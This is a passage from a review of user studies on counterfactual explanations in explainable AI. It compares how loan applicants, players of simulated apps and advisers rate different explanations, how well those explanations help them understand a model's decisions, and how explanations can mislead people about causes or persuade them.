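In *Evaluating the Usefulness of Counterfactual Explanations from Bayesian Networks*, Butz, Hommersom and colleagues (2024) later checked whether participants in the same survey had simply picked the change with the better chance of success. For loans, the last column of the table suggests that participants tended to pick changes with slightly better odds, but more likely those changes appealed to them for some other reason. Participants never saw the probabilities, and five of the seven loan changes gave almost the same chance of approval, between 43% and 45%.

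One question came close to testing a feature that can't change, though a young adult can become an adult by waiting. Participants chose between borrowing less and being "an adult instead of a young adult", and 80% chose borrowing less. Most of them ranked the amount borrowed as the easiest thing to change and age as the hardest. But borrowing less was also the change most likely to succeed.

The survey also shows that researchers can badly misjudge what others find easy. Participants agreed with the researchers about which option was more actionable in only 62% of answers. In one question, the researchers treated doing yoga as more actionable than taking a tablet for heartburn, which many people would dispute. An experiment that relied on the researchers' labels would have mixed up easy and hard changes in more than a third of cases.

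### How refused applicants react to advice

In *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, Langer and Valera (2024) asked 138 people to imagine that five banks had turned them down for a home loan. Just over half had applied for a bank loan before. Participants read the five rejection letters in random order and were not asked to choose between the explanations. One letter gave no reason, one said the applicant's bank balance was too low, and one said their monthly income was too low. Of the other two, one said the applicant would be more likely to be approved in future with a 10% higher income, and the other said the same of asking for a 10% smaller loan.

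After each letter, participants rated how actionable it was, how attractive the bank was, and how fair the decision was. They also rated how well the bank had explained itself (informational justice) and how just the procedure was, for example whether it was free of bias (procedural justice). The averages below are derived from the paper's statistical estimates and are on scales from 1 to 5.

| Letter | Actionability | Attractiveness of the bank | Fairness | Informational justice | Procedural justice |
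|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 1.71 | 2.04 | 2.08 | 1.69 | 2.42 |
| A reason only (two letters) | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.97 | 2.90 | 3.08 |
| Raise income by 10% | 3.55 | 3.20 | 3.21 | 3.29 | 3.18 |
| Ask for 10% less | 3.94 | 3.00 | 3.37 | 3.35 | 3.18 |

Advice improved every rating compared with a reason alone, but most of the improvement came from getting a reason. Informational justice, for example, rose by 1.21 points when the bank gave a reason and by another 0.42 when it gave advice. Procedural justice rose by 0.66 and then by only 0.10, and the 0.10 difference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for experience of applying for loans.

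The researchers had expected participants to prefer the letter about the loan amount, because asking for less money is easier than earning more. Participants did rate that letter as more actionable, but they found the bank less attractive, and their ratings of fairness and justice didn't reliably differ. Langer and Valera suggest that people imagine wanting the full amount for a purpose, so a bank that tells them to ask for less is unappealing. If so, measures of effort are incomplete, because asking for a smaller loan takes no work but gives up some of what the applicant wanted.

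The two changes may also have differed in difficulty, not just in kind. The researchers acknowledge that a 10% rise in income might feel about as demanding as a 30% cut in the loan. Participants also read all five letters, which encouraged them to compare the banks and probably made the differences larger than they would be for someone who gets only one letter.

A bigger difficulty is that the letters with advice also contained more information. "Due to insufficient monthly income" doesn't show how far short the applicant fell, whereas "increased your monthly income by 10%" gives a rough idea. Participants may therefore have liked these letters because they made the decision clearer, rather than because they gave advice. The researchers raise this possibility, and also note that an applicant who follows the advice may react especially badly if the bank refuses her again.

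### Spelling out the steps

A counterfactual can describe a possible change without instructions for making it. Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021), in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, tested whether people want those instructions. They compared three explanations in each of 15 loan scenarios. The first gave only the required change, such as an income above $42,000. The second added a general action, such as reducing total debt, and the third added a specific one, such as paying off a car loan.

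The 54 participants ranked the specific action first about 50% of the time, the general action 26% and the plain counterfactual 24%. If they had ranked at random, each would have come first a third of the time. Participants preferred specific instructions, but a general instruction was barely more popular than none. The preference varied with the scenario and the participant. According to Langer and Valera, some people thought it impolite to tell an applicant to increase their income by changing jobs.

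These participants played a loan officer deciding what to tell a customer, so the results show what people would be willing to say rather than what they would like to hear. An officer may worry about sounding condescending, while an applicant may worry more about whether they can afford to pay off the car.

Three years later, an overlapping team tried to replace researchers' intuitions about actionability with a questionnaire. In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024) call an explanation actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision. They adapted questions from tools for judging materials such as patient leaflets and security advice, and ended up with seven statements. Two are directly about action: whether the information helps the reader find at least one feasible action, and whether it helps them break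 an action into steps. The others cover clarity, the reasons for the decision, personal relevance, social appropriateness, and whether the reader can correct misunderstandings about their situation.

To test the tool, the researchers recruited 165 online workers. About half chose the more actionable explanation from each pair they saw, and the rest rated explanations using the seven statements. Both groups evaluated counterfactuals, prototypes, and directive explanations, which spell out steps. In the direct comparisons, people found directive explanations the most actionable and prototypes the least. The ratings broadly agreed, with directive explanations scoring better than counterfactuals for identifying steps, but not reliably better for finding a feasible action. One participant assumed that the average person would already know how to improve a credit score.

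The ratings also depended on the setting. Some participants imagined that they had applied for a loan. Others imagined supervising an employee who a model predicted would resign, and read explanations meant to help them keep the employee. The applicants rated counterfactuals and directive explanations as more personally relevant and more socially appropriate than prototypes. The supervisors' ratings of relevance and appropriateness didn't reliably differ between the types of explanation.

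The researchers attribute the difference to the role, since an explanation about someone else's working life is not personally relevant to a supervisor. This is plausible, but the decision also changed, from loans to resignations. The researchers themselves say it isn't appropriate to compare the two sets of ratings directly. A cleaner test would give the same explanation of the same refusal to people playing the applicant and people playing the loan officer.

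All these ratings measure perceived actionability, and people can be wrong about whether they know what to do after reading an explanation. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), people who saw explanations listing the relevance of each feature thought they knew enough to change the outcome. When tested, they did about as well as people who saw no explanation.

### Which properties the experiments separate

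The next table shows why it is difficult to tell which part of actionability people care about. It includes the experiment in which Choudhury and colleagues estimated how hard each participant found each change.

| Study | What differed between explanations | What it mixes together or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Butz and colleagues | How easy each participant found the change | Mixes ability, effort and the directness of the cause |
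| Langer and Valera (the two letters with advice) | Higher income or smaller loan | Mixes ability, effort and the sacrifice involved |
| Singh and colleagues, 2021 | Whether the explanation added an action | Mixes instructions with extra detail |
| Tominaga and colleagues | Size of the change | Leaves out changes that a participant couldn't make |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Each participant's difficulty weights | Leaves out implausible changes |

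The last two studies come closest to isolating the effect of effort, because they excluded many of the changes that people couldn't make. Effort seemed to matter in both, although the size of a change is only a rough measure of the effort it takes.

None of these studies isolates the effect of whether a feature can change at all, or of whether a particular person can change it. To test the effect of personal ability, researchers could give the same advice to people who can follow it and people who can't. Tominaga and colleagues collected some of the data needed for such a test. They asked each participant which suggested changes were impossible for them, and 72 of the 1,810 evaluations involved at least one. They excluded those evaluations as impractical, although they could have shown how people respond to advice that suits others but not them.

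### When people want advice and when they want a reason

People can only want a way to change a decision if they are unhappy with it. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations of decisions that people would want to reverse with explanations of decisions that they wouldn't. Each question showed a counterfactual beside a ranked list of the features that mattered most. Some lists included only features that had counted towards the decision, and others also included features that had counted against it.

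In the first study, 216 people answered six questions about online advertisements and six about refused loans. In the second, 960 people each answered six questions about a loan that a bank had either granted or refused, for either a laptop or a house. The researchers estimated a preference score for each type of explanation. The table converts these scores into how often, as a percentage, a person with average preferences would choose the list over the counterfactual if the two were otherwise alike.

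| Decision | List of features that counted towards it | List of features on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Showing an advertisement | 77% | 53% |
| Granting a laptop loan | 72% | 86% |
| Granting a mortgage | 80% | 83% |
| Refusing a laptop loan | 55% | 57% |
| Refusing loans in the first study | 46% | 44% |

Counterfactuals were clearly unpopular when the bank had granted the loan. Most of this aversion disappeared after a refusal, including the refusal of a mortgage, but participants showed no significant preference for either format.

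Ramon and colleagues had predicted this pattern partly because people tend to favour positive information. A counterfactual shows a refused applicant how to get the loan, but it shows a successful applicant how she could have failed to get it, which she may find unpleasant or pointless. The lists were also more visual, and counterfactuals could contain awkward double negatives. These differences in format could explain some of the general dislike of counterfactuals, but they don't easily explain why that dislike shrank after a refusal.

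Counterfactuals didn't beat the lists, although they should have if refused applicants mainly wanted to know what to do next. In the study by Langer and Valera, however, advice beat a bare reason. People may prefer advice to a bare reason but not to a detailed one. The letters in that study gave a single reason in a few words, while the lists in the other study gave three or six features. Respondents in both of Ramon's studies also preferred explanations with six features to those with three in nearly every condition, which suggests that many people wanted a fuller account.

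The results may also not hold for actual applicants, because respondents chose what a character in a short scenario would prefer, not what they would prefer themselves. Similarly, people who experience a failure tend to imagine different alternatives from people who only read about one.

Tominaga and colleagues asked participants to rate separately whether each suggestion was a reasonable explanation for their refusal and whether they would carry it out. Participants were often willing to make small changes but found them unreasonable as explanations. One participant, offered a change from under two hours of teleworking a day to between two and four, wrote "Almost same" and gave the lowest rating for reasonableness. Another, whose suggestion included rising from employee to company president, wrote "The career is too different" and gave the highest rating.

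The participants who doubted the small changes were right. The researchers had refused everyone under a hidden rule that the loan was too large for their income. The explanations didn't mention income, and more teleworking would have made no difference. People who only want advice may not mind a trivial change if it works, but those who want a reason for the refusal expect one weighty enough to justify it.

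### Reasons that nobody can change

An applicant may most need to know about a reason she cannot change. Suppose the bank's model lowered the 41-year-old nurse's score because of her age, but would still approve a loan of £9,500. If she were told only to ask for £9,500, she would get some money but wouldn't learn that she might have grounds to contest the decision.

Ruling out changes to features the applicant can't alter can also leave the applicant with no explanation. In a demonstration from *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals*, the search found no counterfactual that changed the decision once the designers locked one of two features.

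Knowing an unchangeable reason can be useful even if the reason is legitimate. Singh and colleagues give the example of an applicant who would have got the loan if she hadn't defaulted in the previous five years, and they note that she can't change a past default. But she could check whether the default is hers, and if the record is right, she would know not to spend a year trying to fix something else.

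Two studies seem to show that people do value changes they can carry out, but neither settles whether people want to hear about the changes they can't. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* found that infeasible explanations got low ratings, but its definition of satisfaction favoured advice. In the survey by Butz and colleagues, most people preferred an explanation with a smaller loan to one with a different age, but the characters in the survey wanted to know what to change. These results show that "be younger" is bad advice, but not that refused applicants would rather not know that their age counted against them.

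Ratings of fairness could be even more misleading. Langer and Valera's rejection letters all listed age among the facts the bank had used, but none gave it as the reason. If one had, participants would presumably have rated the decision as less fair, and that can be the right response to an accurate explanation of a bad decision. A bank that chose its explanations to get high fairness ratings would cite income instead, even if its model relied on age.

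*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* offers some evidence that focusing on actionable facts has a drawback. Its participants were worse at predicting outcomes with counterfactual explanations than with no explanation. The researchers suggest that counterfactuals draw attention to what people can act on and away from everything else, and warn that firms could use them to withhold information. The suggestion about attention is a conjecture, because the experiment compared counterfactuals with other types of explanation, not counterfactuals about changeable facts with those about unchangeable ones.

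The objection also has limits, because an applicant sees only her own explanation and discrimination is often easier to recognise across many cases. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) argues that counterfactuals could reveal discrimination against women if gender, or words associated with women, frequently appeared in them. Only someone who had collected many explanations, such as a regulator, could notice this. Allowing counterfactuals to change age also wouldn't expose a model that discriminates only through features correlated with age.

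Explanations that mention only changeable features can hide another kind of unfairness. Altmeyer and colleagues warn that a model's owner could deliberately base explanations on features that some groups find harder to change. For example, a bank could tell everyone to work longer hours, knowing that people who care for relatives rarely can. Each explanation would count as actionable if the same rule applied to everyone, and only constraints set for each person would reveal the problem.

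The ratings and the objection may be compatible because they concern different goals. Researchers could test this by asking some rejected loan applicants to plan their next application and others to decide whether to complain, while varying whether the explanation names age or the size of the loan. If the objection is correct, people planning an application should prefer the explanation about loan size, and people considering a complaint should prefer the one about age. None of the experiments discussed here asked participants to decide whether to complain.

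## Whether the explanations people like help them understand and decide

To find out whether an explanation has taught people how a system works or helped them get a different decision, researchers have to set them a task they can get right or wrong, such as predicting the system's next decision or planning a second application. Several teams have done this and also asked participants for their opinions, and participants often preferred explanations that helped them little more than the alternatives did. In one set of experiments, the least popular explanation led to the best plans when the popular one's advice would have taken too long to follow.

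### Predicting a system's decisions

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested objective understanding with a simulated app called SafeLimit, which decides whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It bases the decision on units of alcohol, body weight, time spent drinking, gender, and whether their stomach is full or empty.

The 127 participants first guessed the app's decision in 40 cases and saw the correct answer after each guess. One group also received counterfactual explanations, such as that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. Another received causal explanations, such as that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A third group saw only the decision. Everyone then predicted 40 new decisions without feedback, and rated their satisfaction and trust on eight questions each.

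| What participants saw | Correct predictions, both phases | Satisfaction (8 to 40) | Trust (8 to 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanations | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanations | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Decisions only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People who saw counterfactual explanations made reliably better predictions than people who saw no explanation. People who saw causal explanations didn't differ reliably from either group. Over all 80 cases, the counterfactual group got about two more right than the causal group and about four more than the group that saw no explanation.

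This is a small benefit, especially since the counterfactuals contained more information. John's counterfactual gave one number of units above the limit and one below it, while the causal explanation only repeated a number that participants could already see.

The difference in ratings was much larger, with satisfaction and trust both more than three-quarters of a standard deviation higher for counterfactual explanations than for causal ones. But counterfactual explanations didn't score reliably higher than decisions shown without an explanation, so their advantage may partly reflect people's dislike of causal explanations that gave them no new information.

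Celar and Byrne report that *Categorical and continuous features in counterfactual explanations of AI systems* (Warren, Byrne and Keane, 2023) also found that people rated counterfactuals higher than causal explanations, though both helped prediction equally. Greta Warren's thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), covers the experiment with 127 people and two more, with 136 and 211. It concludes that counterfactuals "slightly improve upon" causal explanations. A single experiment with about 40 people per group could easily miss an advantage that small, so counterfactuals may still help understanding slightly more. But the results do rule out a difference in understanding as large as the difference in ratings.

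### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Celar and Byrne matched the content of the two kinds of explanation more closely. They worded the counterfactuals as "if she had drunk more units", without a number, and the causal explanations as "because she drank few units". People still rated the counterfactuals higher but predicted no better with them, so this pattern doesn't depend on the counterfactuals including extra numbers.

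About half of the 177 participants learned about SafeLimit. The others learned about ChemSafe, an invented app that decides whether a chemical is safe to handle. The researchers made ChemSafe by relabelling the facts in the SafeLimit cases, so both apps followed the same rule. Units of alcohol became pH, and a full or empty stomach became one of two technical ratings. Participants correctly predicted 66% of SafeLimit's decisions but only 56% of ChemSafe's. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

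Much of the success with SafeLimit probably came from what people already knew about alcohol. In a further experiment with 184 people, Celar and Byrne reversed every decision and explanation, so that in SafeLimit drinking less appeared to put people over the limit. Participants' predictions matched the reversed SafeLimit only 42% of the time. Otherwise they gave the answer that is true of alcohol, despite having just seen 16 examples to the contrary. Their predictions matched the reversed ChemSafe 52% of the time.

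The preference for counterfactuals also disappeared when the decisions were wrong. Participants rated both kinds of explanation equally helpful. They rated both much less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, because they had no way to spot the mistakes about chemicals.

Similarly, someone who was refused a loan may predict many of her bank's decisions because she knows that banks prefer applicants with high incomes and low debts. But that knowledge won't help her discover a rule that only this bank's model uses, such as a penalty for applicants over 40.

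### Categories and quantities

The kind of fact a case focused on affected accuracy more than the kind of explanation did. Participants in the first SafeLimit experiment predicted better when the fact was gender or stomach fullness, which each had two possible values, than when it was weight, units or drinking time. They also improved between the practice and test cases for gender and stomach fullness, but not for the three quantities.

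The researchers found no sign that this pattern depended on the explanations, so it isn't evidence that counterfactuals work especially well for categories. Warren and colleagues suggest the number of possible values may matter more than whether a fact is a category. Their cases included 60 different drinking times and 36 weights. People can quickly learn that drinking on an empty stomach makes someone more likely to be over the limit, but they need many more examples to learn how weight and drinking time affect the result.

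Designers could use this finding by describing quantities as categories. The paper suggests that an applicant may more easily understand that her credit score must go from bad to good than from 3.4 to 4.6. However, the simpler wording leaves out how much her score must improve. Facts that are easy to understand may also be hard to act on. For example, participants were most accurate about gender, which a driver can't change.

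Counterfactuals with the same content can also differ in format. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined how the type and presentation of counterfactuals affect understanding among people without technical training.

### Making one's own decision

Celar and Byrne also tested whether counterfactuals help people more when the decision is their own. They gave another 173 people the same explanations, then asked them to imagine that the new cases described themselves. Instead of predicting the app's decision, participants said whether they would drive or handle the chemical. An answer counted as accurate if it matched what the app would have decided. This time, people who had seen counterfactuals were more accurate than people who had seen causal explanations.

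However, counterfactuals led to better decisions than causal explanations in only eight of the 16 cases. Causal explanations did better in six, and there was little difference in the other two. Judging by the midpoints of the reported confidence intervals, counterfactuals raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points when the activity was safe and lowered it by about 8 points when it wasn't, so the overall gain was only three or four points.

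Celar and Byrne suggest that explanations have more effect when they mention a bad outcome. A counterfactual mentions one when the real outcome was good, for example by saying that Elliot would have been over the limit on an empty stomach. But participants made their own decisions about new cases that came without explanations, and both groups had already seen equal numbers of good and bad outcomes.

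A simpler description of the results is that people who had seen counterfactuals were more willing to go ahead, whether or not it was safe. This made them more accurate in safe cases and less accurate in dangerous ones. The accuracy score also counts both errors equally, although driving over the limit is much worse than taking an unnecessary taxi. The experiment shows that the wording of explanations can affect people's decisions, but it is weak evidence that counterfactuals improve them.

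### Better and worse alternatives

A counterfactual can describe how things could have gone better or worse. *For Better or Worse* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023) compared the two using a version of the alien-feeding game. Players had earlier done better in that game when shown the smallest changes than when shown examples from the training data.

The researchers divided 161 people into four groups. After every second round, one group saw slightly better diets than the ones they had chosen, another saw slightly worse diets, and a third saw one of each. The fourth saw only a summary of their past choices. The best strategy was to feed the aliens five leaves of one plant and one or two leaves of another.

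Players who saw only better diets did best. From round 4 of 12, their packs were reliably larger than those of players who saw no explanations. They were also reliably ahead of players who saw only worse diets by round 7, and of the mixed group by round 8. Seeing only worse diets was no more useful than seeing no explanation. By the end, the mixed group did better than the players who saw only worse diets and those who saw no explanations.

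After the game, players made ten judgments about which plants had mattered and which hadn't, and rated the feedback.

| Feedback | Correct judgments about plants (of 10) | Average rating of the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Better diets | 6.6 | 0.76 |
| One better and one worse | 6.0 | 0.75 |
| Worse diets | 5.2 | 0.71 |
| No explanation | 6.7 | 0.76 |

The only reliable difference in knowledge was between players who saw better diets and those who saw worse ones. The high score among players who received no explanation is probably misleading, because the researchers left out players who answered "I do not know", and that group had many of them. The ratings didn't differ reliably. Players who received no explanation found their feedback as clear and usable as the players whose feedback had helped them most found theirs.

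Kuhl and colleagues suggest that seeing better alternatives motivates people who are trying to improve. But players may simply have copied the suggested diets, as they may have in the earlier version of the game. Someone shown a worse diet has nothing to copy and learns only what to avoid. A refused applicant also needs a course of action that works, so better alternatives should suit her too.

### What an algorithm can't know about an applicant

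Barocas and colleagues argued that an algorithm cannot account for everything that makes a change easy or hard for a particular person, because much of it isn't in the data. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) gives the example of an applicant who is told to increase her income but can't work more shifts because of childcare. She might be able to use less of her credit limit by paying for some purchases with a debit card, but if the explanation mentions only income, she can't know that this would help.

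A list of the main reasons for the refusal might help her more, even though it doesn't say how much she needs to change. If it includes both income and use of credit, she can work on whichever is easier for her. Upadhyay and colleagues therefore expected counterfactuals to lead to more successful applications than lists of reasons, but to worse plans when applicants faced an obstacle that wasn't in the algorithm's data.

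They tested this in three experiments, with 100, 100 and 102 people in the analyses. Participants acted as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had between zero and five stars in each of four skills. Participants chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable, and each course added one star. A model that gave each skill a fixed weight then accepted or rejected the new application.

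The students needed to be accepted quickly because they were struggling to pay rent and might have to drop out. Participants earned a bonus of 5 cents for a plan that succeeded in two semesters, 1 cent for one that succeeded in three, and nothing for one that failed.

The model's explanation appeared as feedback from the hiring manager. The counterfactual was the closest set of star ratings that would have got the student accepted. The list ranked the three most important skills without saying how many stars the student needed. Seven combinations of courses would lead to acceptance, and on some timetables students could complete any of them in two semesters. On others, the counterfactual's courses took three semesters, and only one combination took two. Neither the model nor the explanation took account of the timetable.

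The later experiments compared the list with two more informative explanations: a pair of counterfactuals and a bar chart that also showed the relative importance of each skill.

| Explanation compared with the list | Applications accepted (explanation / list) | Semesters when the timetable suited the advice | Semesters when it conflicted | Preferred the explanation to the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
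| One counterfactual | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.00 / 2.08 | 2.90 / 2.47 | 74% |
| Bar chart | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.09 / 2.06 | 2.62 / 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.00 / 2.01 | 2.95 / 2.36 | 75% |

A single counterfactual didn't reliably increase acceptance, although copying it would have worked every time. To save time, some participants followed only part of the advice and guessed which other courses would make up for the rest. This may be why about a fifth of the plans failed.

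Counterfactuals led to slightly faster plans than the list when the timetable suited the counterfactual, and much slower plans when the timetable didn't. In the second case, successful plans made with the counterfactual took an average of 2.90 semesters. Every successful plan took two or three semesters, so about nine in ten of these took three, compared with slightly fewer than half of those made with the list. If acceptance on these timetables was close to the overall rate, about 41% of all plans made with the list got the student accepted in two semesters, compared with about 8% of those made with the counterfactual.

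Participants' comments help explain the difference. With counterfactuals, most followed the recommended courses closely. With the list, they mentioned time more often, and many skipped the most important skill if its courses came late and took more courses in the second most important skill instead. The bar chart seems to have discouraged this. One participant took two courses in the top skill because it looked almost twice as important as the others. The chart's extra information was accurate, but it led to slightly slower plans.

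Two counterfactuals raised acceptance well above the list's rate. Their effect on speed depended on the timetable. When one of them suited the timetable, participants usually chose it and averaged 2.13 semesters, compared with 2.34 for the list. When neither did, participants almost always accepted the delay, and some thought they had no choice. A second counterfactual therefore helps if it offers a route that suits the person, but it doesn't show people how to find a third route.

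The advice met the usual computed standards for a good counterfactual. It was as close as possible to the student's actual record and would have led to acceptance. The data set contained every possible combination of stars, so the recommended record was always in the data too. The advice still didn't help when a course the student needed was available only in the third semester.

The experiments don't show how often this happens, because Upadhyay and colleagues built the conflict into the task. They consider the conflicting timetables more realistic, since no algorithm knows everything about a person's life. They describe their negative results as proof that counterfactuals can fail, which would hold even if the conflict were rare.

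The task also suited a list unusually well, because the model added up four weighted skills and the same ranking of skills was therefore correct for every student. A short list would give less guidance if, for example, a higher income helped only applicants with little debt. The participants were also advising imaginary students for a few cents, rather than planning their own lives.

Participants gave their preferences at the end, after seeing a rejected student's record and both explanations but no timetable. They knew how many of their plans had succeeded, but not which explanation had worked better. Since they saw no timetable conflict, their preference for counterfactuals, which gave a sufficient change, was reasonable. People in other studies similarly rated explanations with specific steps as more actionable. Participants who preferred counterfactuals liked the exact numbers, while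 some who preferred the list said it gave them more choice.

### Mistaking a model's patterns for causes

Someone who understands what would change a model's prediction may still draw the wrong conclusion about what would change the outcome in the world. Most AI systems learn correlations. People with high salaries often wear expensive clothes, so a program can use clothes to help predict salary, but buying expensive clothes won't raise a person's salary. Tešić and Hahn (2022) argue in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions* that counterfactual explanations encourage this mistake because people normally use counterfactuals to talk about causes.

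In their first experiment, 93 people considered how a friend called Tom could earn more. One group read nothing about AI. Another read that an AI system had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third also received a counterfactual about each of nine facts, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. For each fact, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they expected people with that feature to earn more, and also rated how strongly they would recommend the change to Tom.

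People who saw the counterfactuals recommended the changes more strongly than either of the other groups. But their expectations of how well the facts would predict salary were no higher than those of people who had seen only the system's prediction, so greater confidence in the facts as predictors can't explain the stronger recommendations. The effect appeared for the seven less obvious facts taken together, which included office plants, expensive haircuts and penthouse flats, but not for getting a degree or changing sector, which participants already recommended strongly.

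Tešić and Hahn then tested a correction with 271 people. Half of each group read a note saying that facts correlated with higher salaries don't necessarily cause them. Those who saw counterfactuals also read that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations described those correlations. The note reduced this group's recommendations to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction. Without the note, the original effect appeared again.

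The effect was fairly small, and recommendations are an indirect measure of what people believe about causes. Someone might recommend an office plant because it is cheap and the AI system mentioned it, without believing that plants raise salaries. The note may also have worked partly because people could guess from it which answer the researchers wanted. The experiment doesn't show whether people would remember the warning later or apply it to a subject they know less about.

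How much harm the mistake does depends on what the person wants. If a bank's model favours applicants with a landline, getting one could secure them the loan, even though it wouldn't make them any better at repaying. But Tom wants his salary to rise, so changing only the model's prediction wouldn't help him. Likewise, in the diabetes scenario that Domnich and colleagues used, raising insulin might improve the model's risk score without making the patient healthier.

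### Persuasion without understanding

An explanation can also persuade people to accept an AI system's choice without helping them judge whether the choice is good. Byrne describes experiments by Dai and colleagues, including herself (2026, in submission), about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain, while the other would have a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

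Most people choose the certain programme when the description mentions lives saved, but the gamble when it mentions deaths. After participants had made the usual choice, an AI system or a human expert recommended the opposite one. Only about a fifth to a quarter switched when the AI system recommended it, compared with about half when the human expert did.

A counterfactual explanation made the AI system more persuasive. Between a third and nearly half of participants switched from their own choice when the system added that this choice would have led to worse outcomes in previous cases. Counterfactuals about better outcomes had a similar effect. A causal explanation, which attributed good previous outcomes to the recommended programme, didn't seem to make the system more persuasive.

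Byrne suggests that counterfactuals lead people to consider possibilities they had overlooked, such as the 400 deaths that come with saving 200 people. The counterfactuals may also have been more persuasive because they compared the two programmes, while the causal explanation gave only the advantages of one. If the comparison is true, it is a good reason to switch, but participants could not check it.

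Whatever made the explanations persuasive, the experiments don't show that they improved understanding. On the figures given, both programmes save 200 people on average, so switching was neither a correction nor a mistake. Participants also didn't have to work out how the system reached its recommendations. An explanation that improves understanding should make people more likely to follow good advice and less likely to follow bad advice, whereas one that is merely persuasive makes them more likely to follow both.

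Studies in which the advice could be wrong have had mixed results. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated app for people with diabetes, in which contrastive explanations made users feel they understood the system better but didn't improve their predictions of what it would do. Users also tended to follow the app's advice even when it was wrong. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* with primary care doctors and members of the public, which suggested that explaining an AI recommendation can sometimes do more harm than good.

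However, in an experiment by Lee and Chew that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, clinicians and laypeople assessing a physical condition relied less on an AI system's wrong answers when they saw counterfactuals than when they saw which features had mattered. In a study by Yacoby and colleagues, judges assessing whether defendants posed a risk before trial at first misread the counterfactuals, then ignored them and relied on their own expertise.

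## Designing explanations for different purposes

The 41-year-old nurse might want an explanation to learn how the bank's model works, to get a loan next time, or to challenge the refusal. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations for all of these purposes, but different counterfactuals are useful for each. Suppose the bank would have approved the loan if she had asked for £9,500, earned £45,000 or been 39. The counterfactual about the loan amount would help her reapply, and the one about her age would help her challenge the refusal.

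### Choosing what is useful to the listener

People seem to take a listener's options into account when they explain something. In *Do as I explain*, Kirfel, Harding and colleagues (2024) proposed that a speaker picks a true explanation that will lead the listener to the best available action. They tested this with 590 people in an imaginary game show, where two switches determine whether a team wins or loses a point. In each round, the blue switch has an 80% chance of turning on and the orange switch has a 20% chance.

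Suppose a team wins a point only when a blue switch and an orange switch are both on, and it has just won one. A teammate who knows the rules but not the probabilities asks why. In the next round, this teammate can turn on one switch by hand. "Because the blue switch turned on" and "because the orange switch turned on" are both true, but the explanation that mentions orange is more useful. Turning on the orange switch would give the team an 80% chance of winning, compared with 20% for the blue one.

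In the model, the probability that a speaker gives an explanation is proportional to

exp(β × [λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × accuracy])

Relevance is the reward the listener can expect after acting on the switch the speaker names. Accuracy is 1 for saying that both explanations are equally good and 0 for singling out one switch, because both switches were on. The weight λ sets the balance between relevance and accuracy, and β measures how reliably speakers choose the highest-scoring explanation.

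The best-fitting values were 0.84 for λ and 3.51 for β. In the example, orange scores 0.84 × 0.8 = 0.67 and blue scores 0.84 × 0.2 = 0.17. Saying that both are equally good scores 0.84 × 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.58 if the teammate then picks a switch at random. The model predicts that 53% of people will name orange, 9% will name blue and 38% will say that both are equally good.

The twelve conditions differed in whether the outcome needed both switches or just one, whether the team was winning or losing points, and what the teammate could do. The next table covers the conditions in which the team loses a point when both switches are on.

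| What the teammate can do to one switch | Chance of avoiding a loss by acting on blue | Chance of avoiding a loss by acting on orange | More useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn it off | 100% | 100% | Neither |
| Lower its chance of turning on by 20 percentage points | 88% | 100% | Orange |
| Set its chance of turning on to 10% | 98% | 92% | Blue |

The facts and the goal are the same in every row, but the best explanation depends on the teammate's options. Earlier experiments found that people usually cite the unusual cause when an outcome needed both causes, and the usual cause when either alone was enough. Kirfel and colleagues found that participants instead tended to name whichever switch was more useful to act on.

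Across conditions, the model's predictions correlated at 0.81 with the shares of people who chose each answer. A version with only relevance reached 0.61, and one with only accuracy reached 0.47. The full model still made some errors. For example, when one switch was enough to lose a point and the teammate could set a switch's chance to 10%, the model predicts that about 50% of people will name blue and 40% will express no preference, but "no preference" was the most common answer.

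The researchers fitted λ and β to the same answers they used to judge the model, so the model might do worse on new data. The experiment also tested what people say, not whether listeners benefit, and the explanations were causal rather than counterfactual. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) develops a related theory, inspired by the idea that explanations answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. It is reasonable to infer that the most useful counterfactual also depends on the listener's goals and options, but the experiment doesn't show this.

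The best counterfactual for the nurse is about the size of the loan if she can manage with £9,500, and about her income if she needs the full £10,000 and can take extra shifts. If the bank doesn't know her goal or her options, it can't tell which one to give her.

### Matching realism to the purpose

The table sets out which kinds of realism seem to suit each purpose.

| Purpose | What helps | What could mislead | What to measure | Basis |
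|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing how the model behaves | Small but visible changes to a few facts | Making cases more typical than the model requires, or leaving out facts nobody can change | Predictions of new decisions, including surprising ones | Limited experimental evidence for small changes, inference for the rest |
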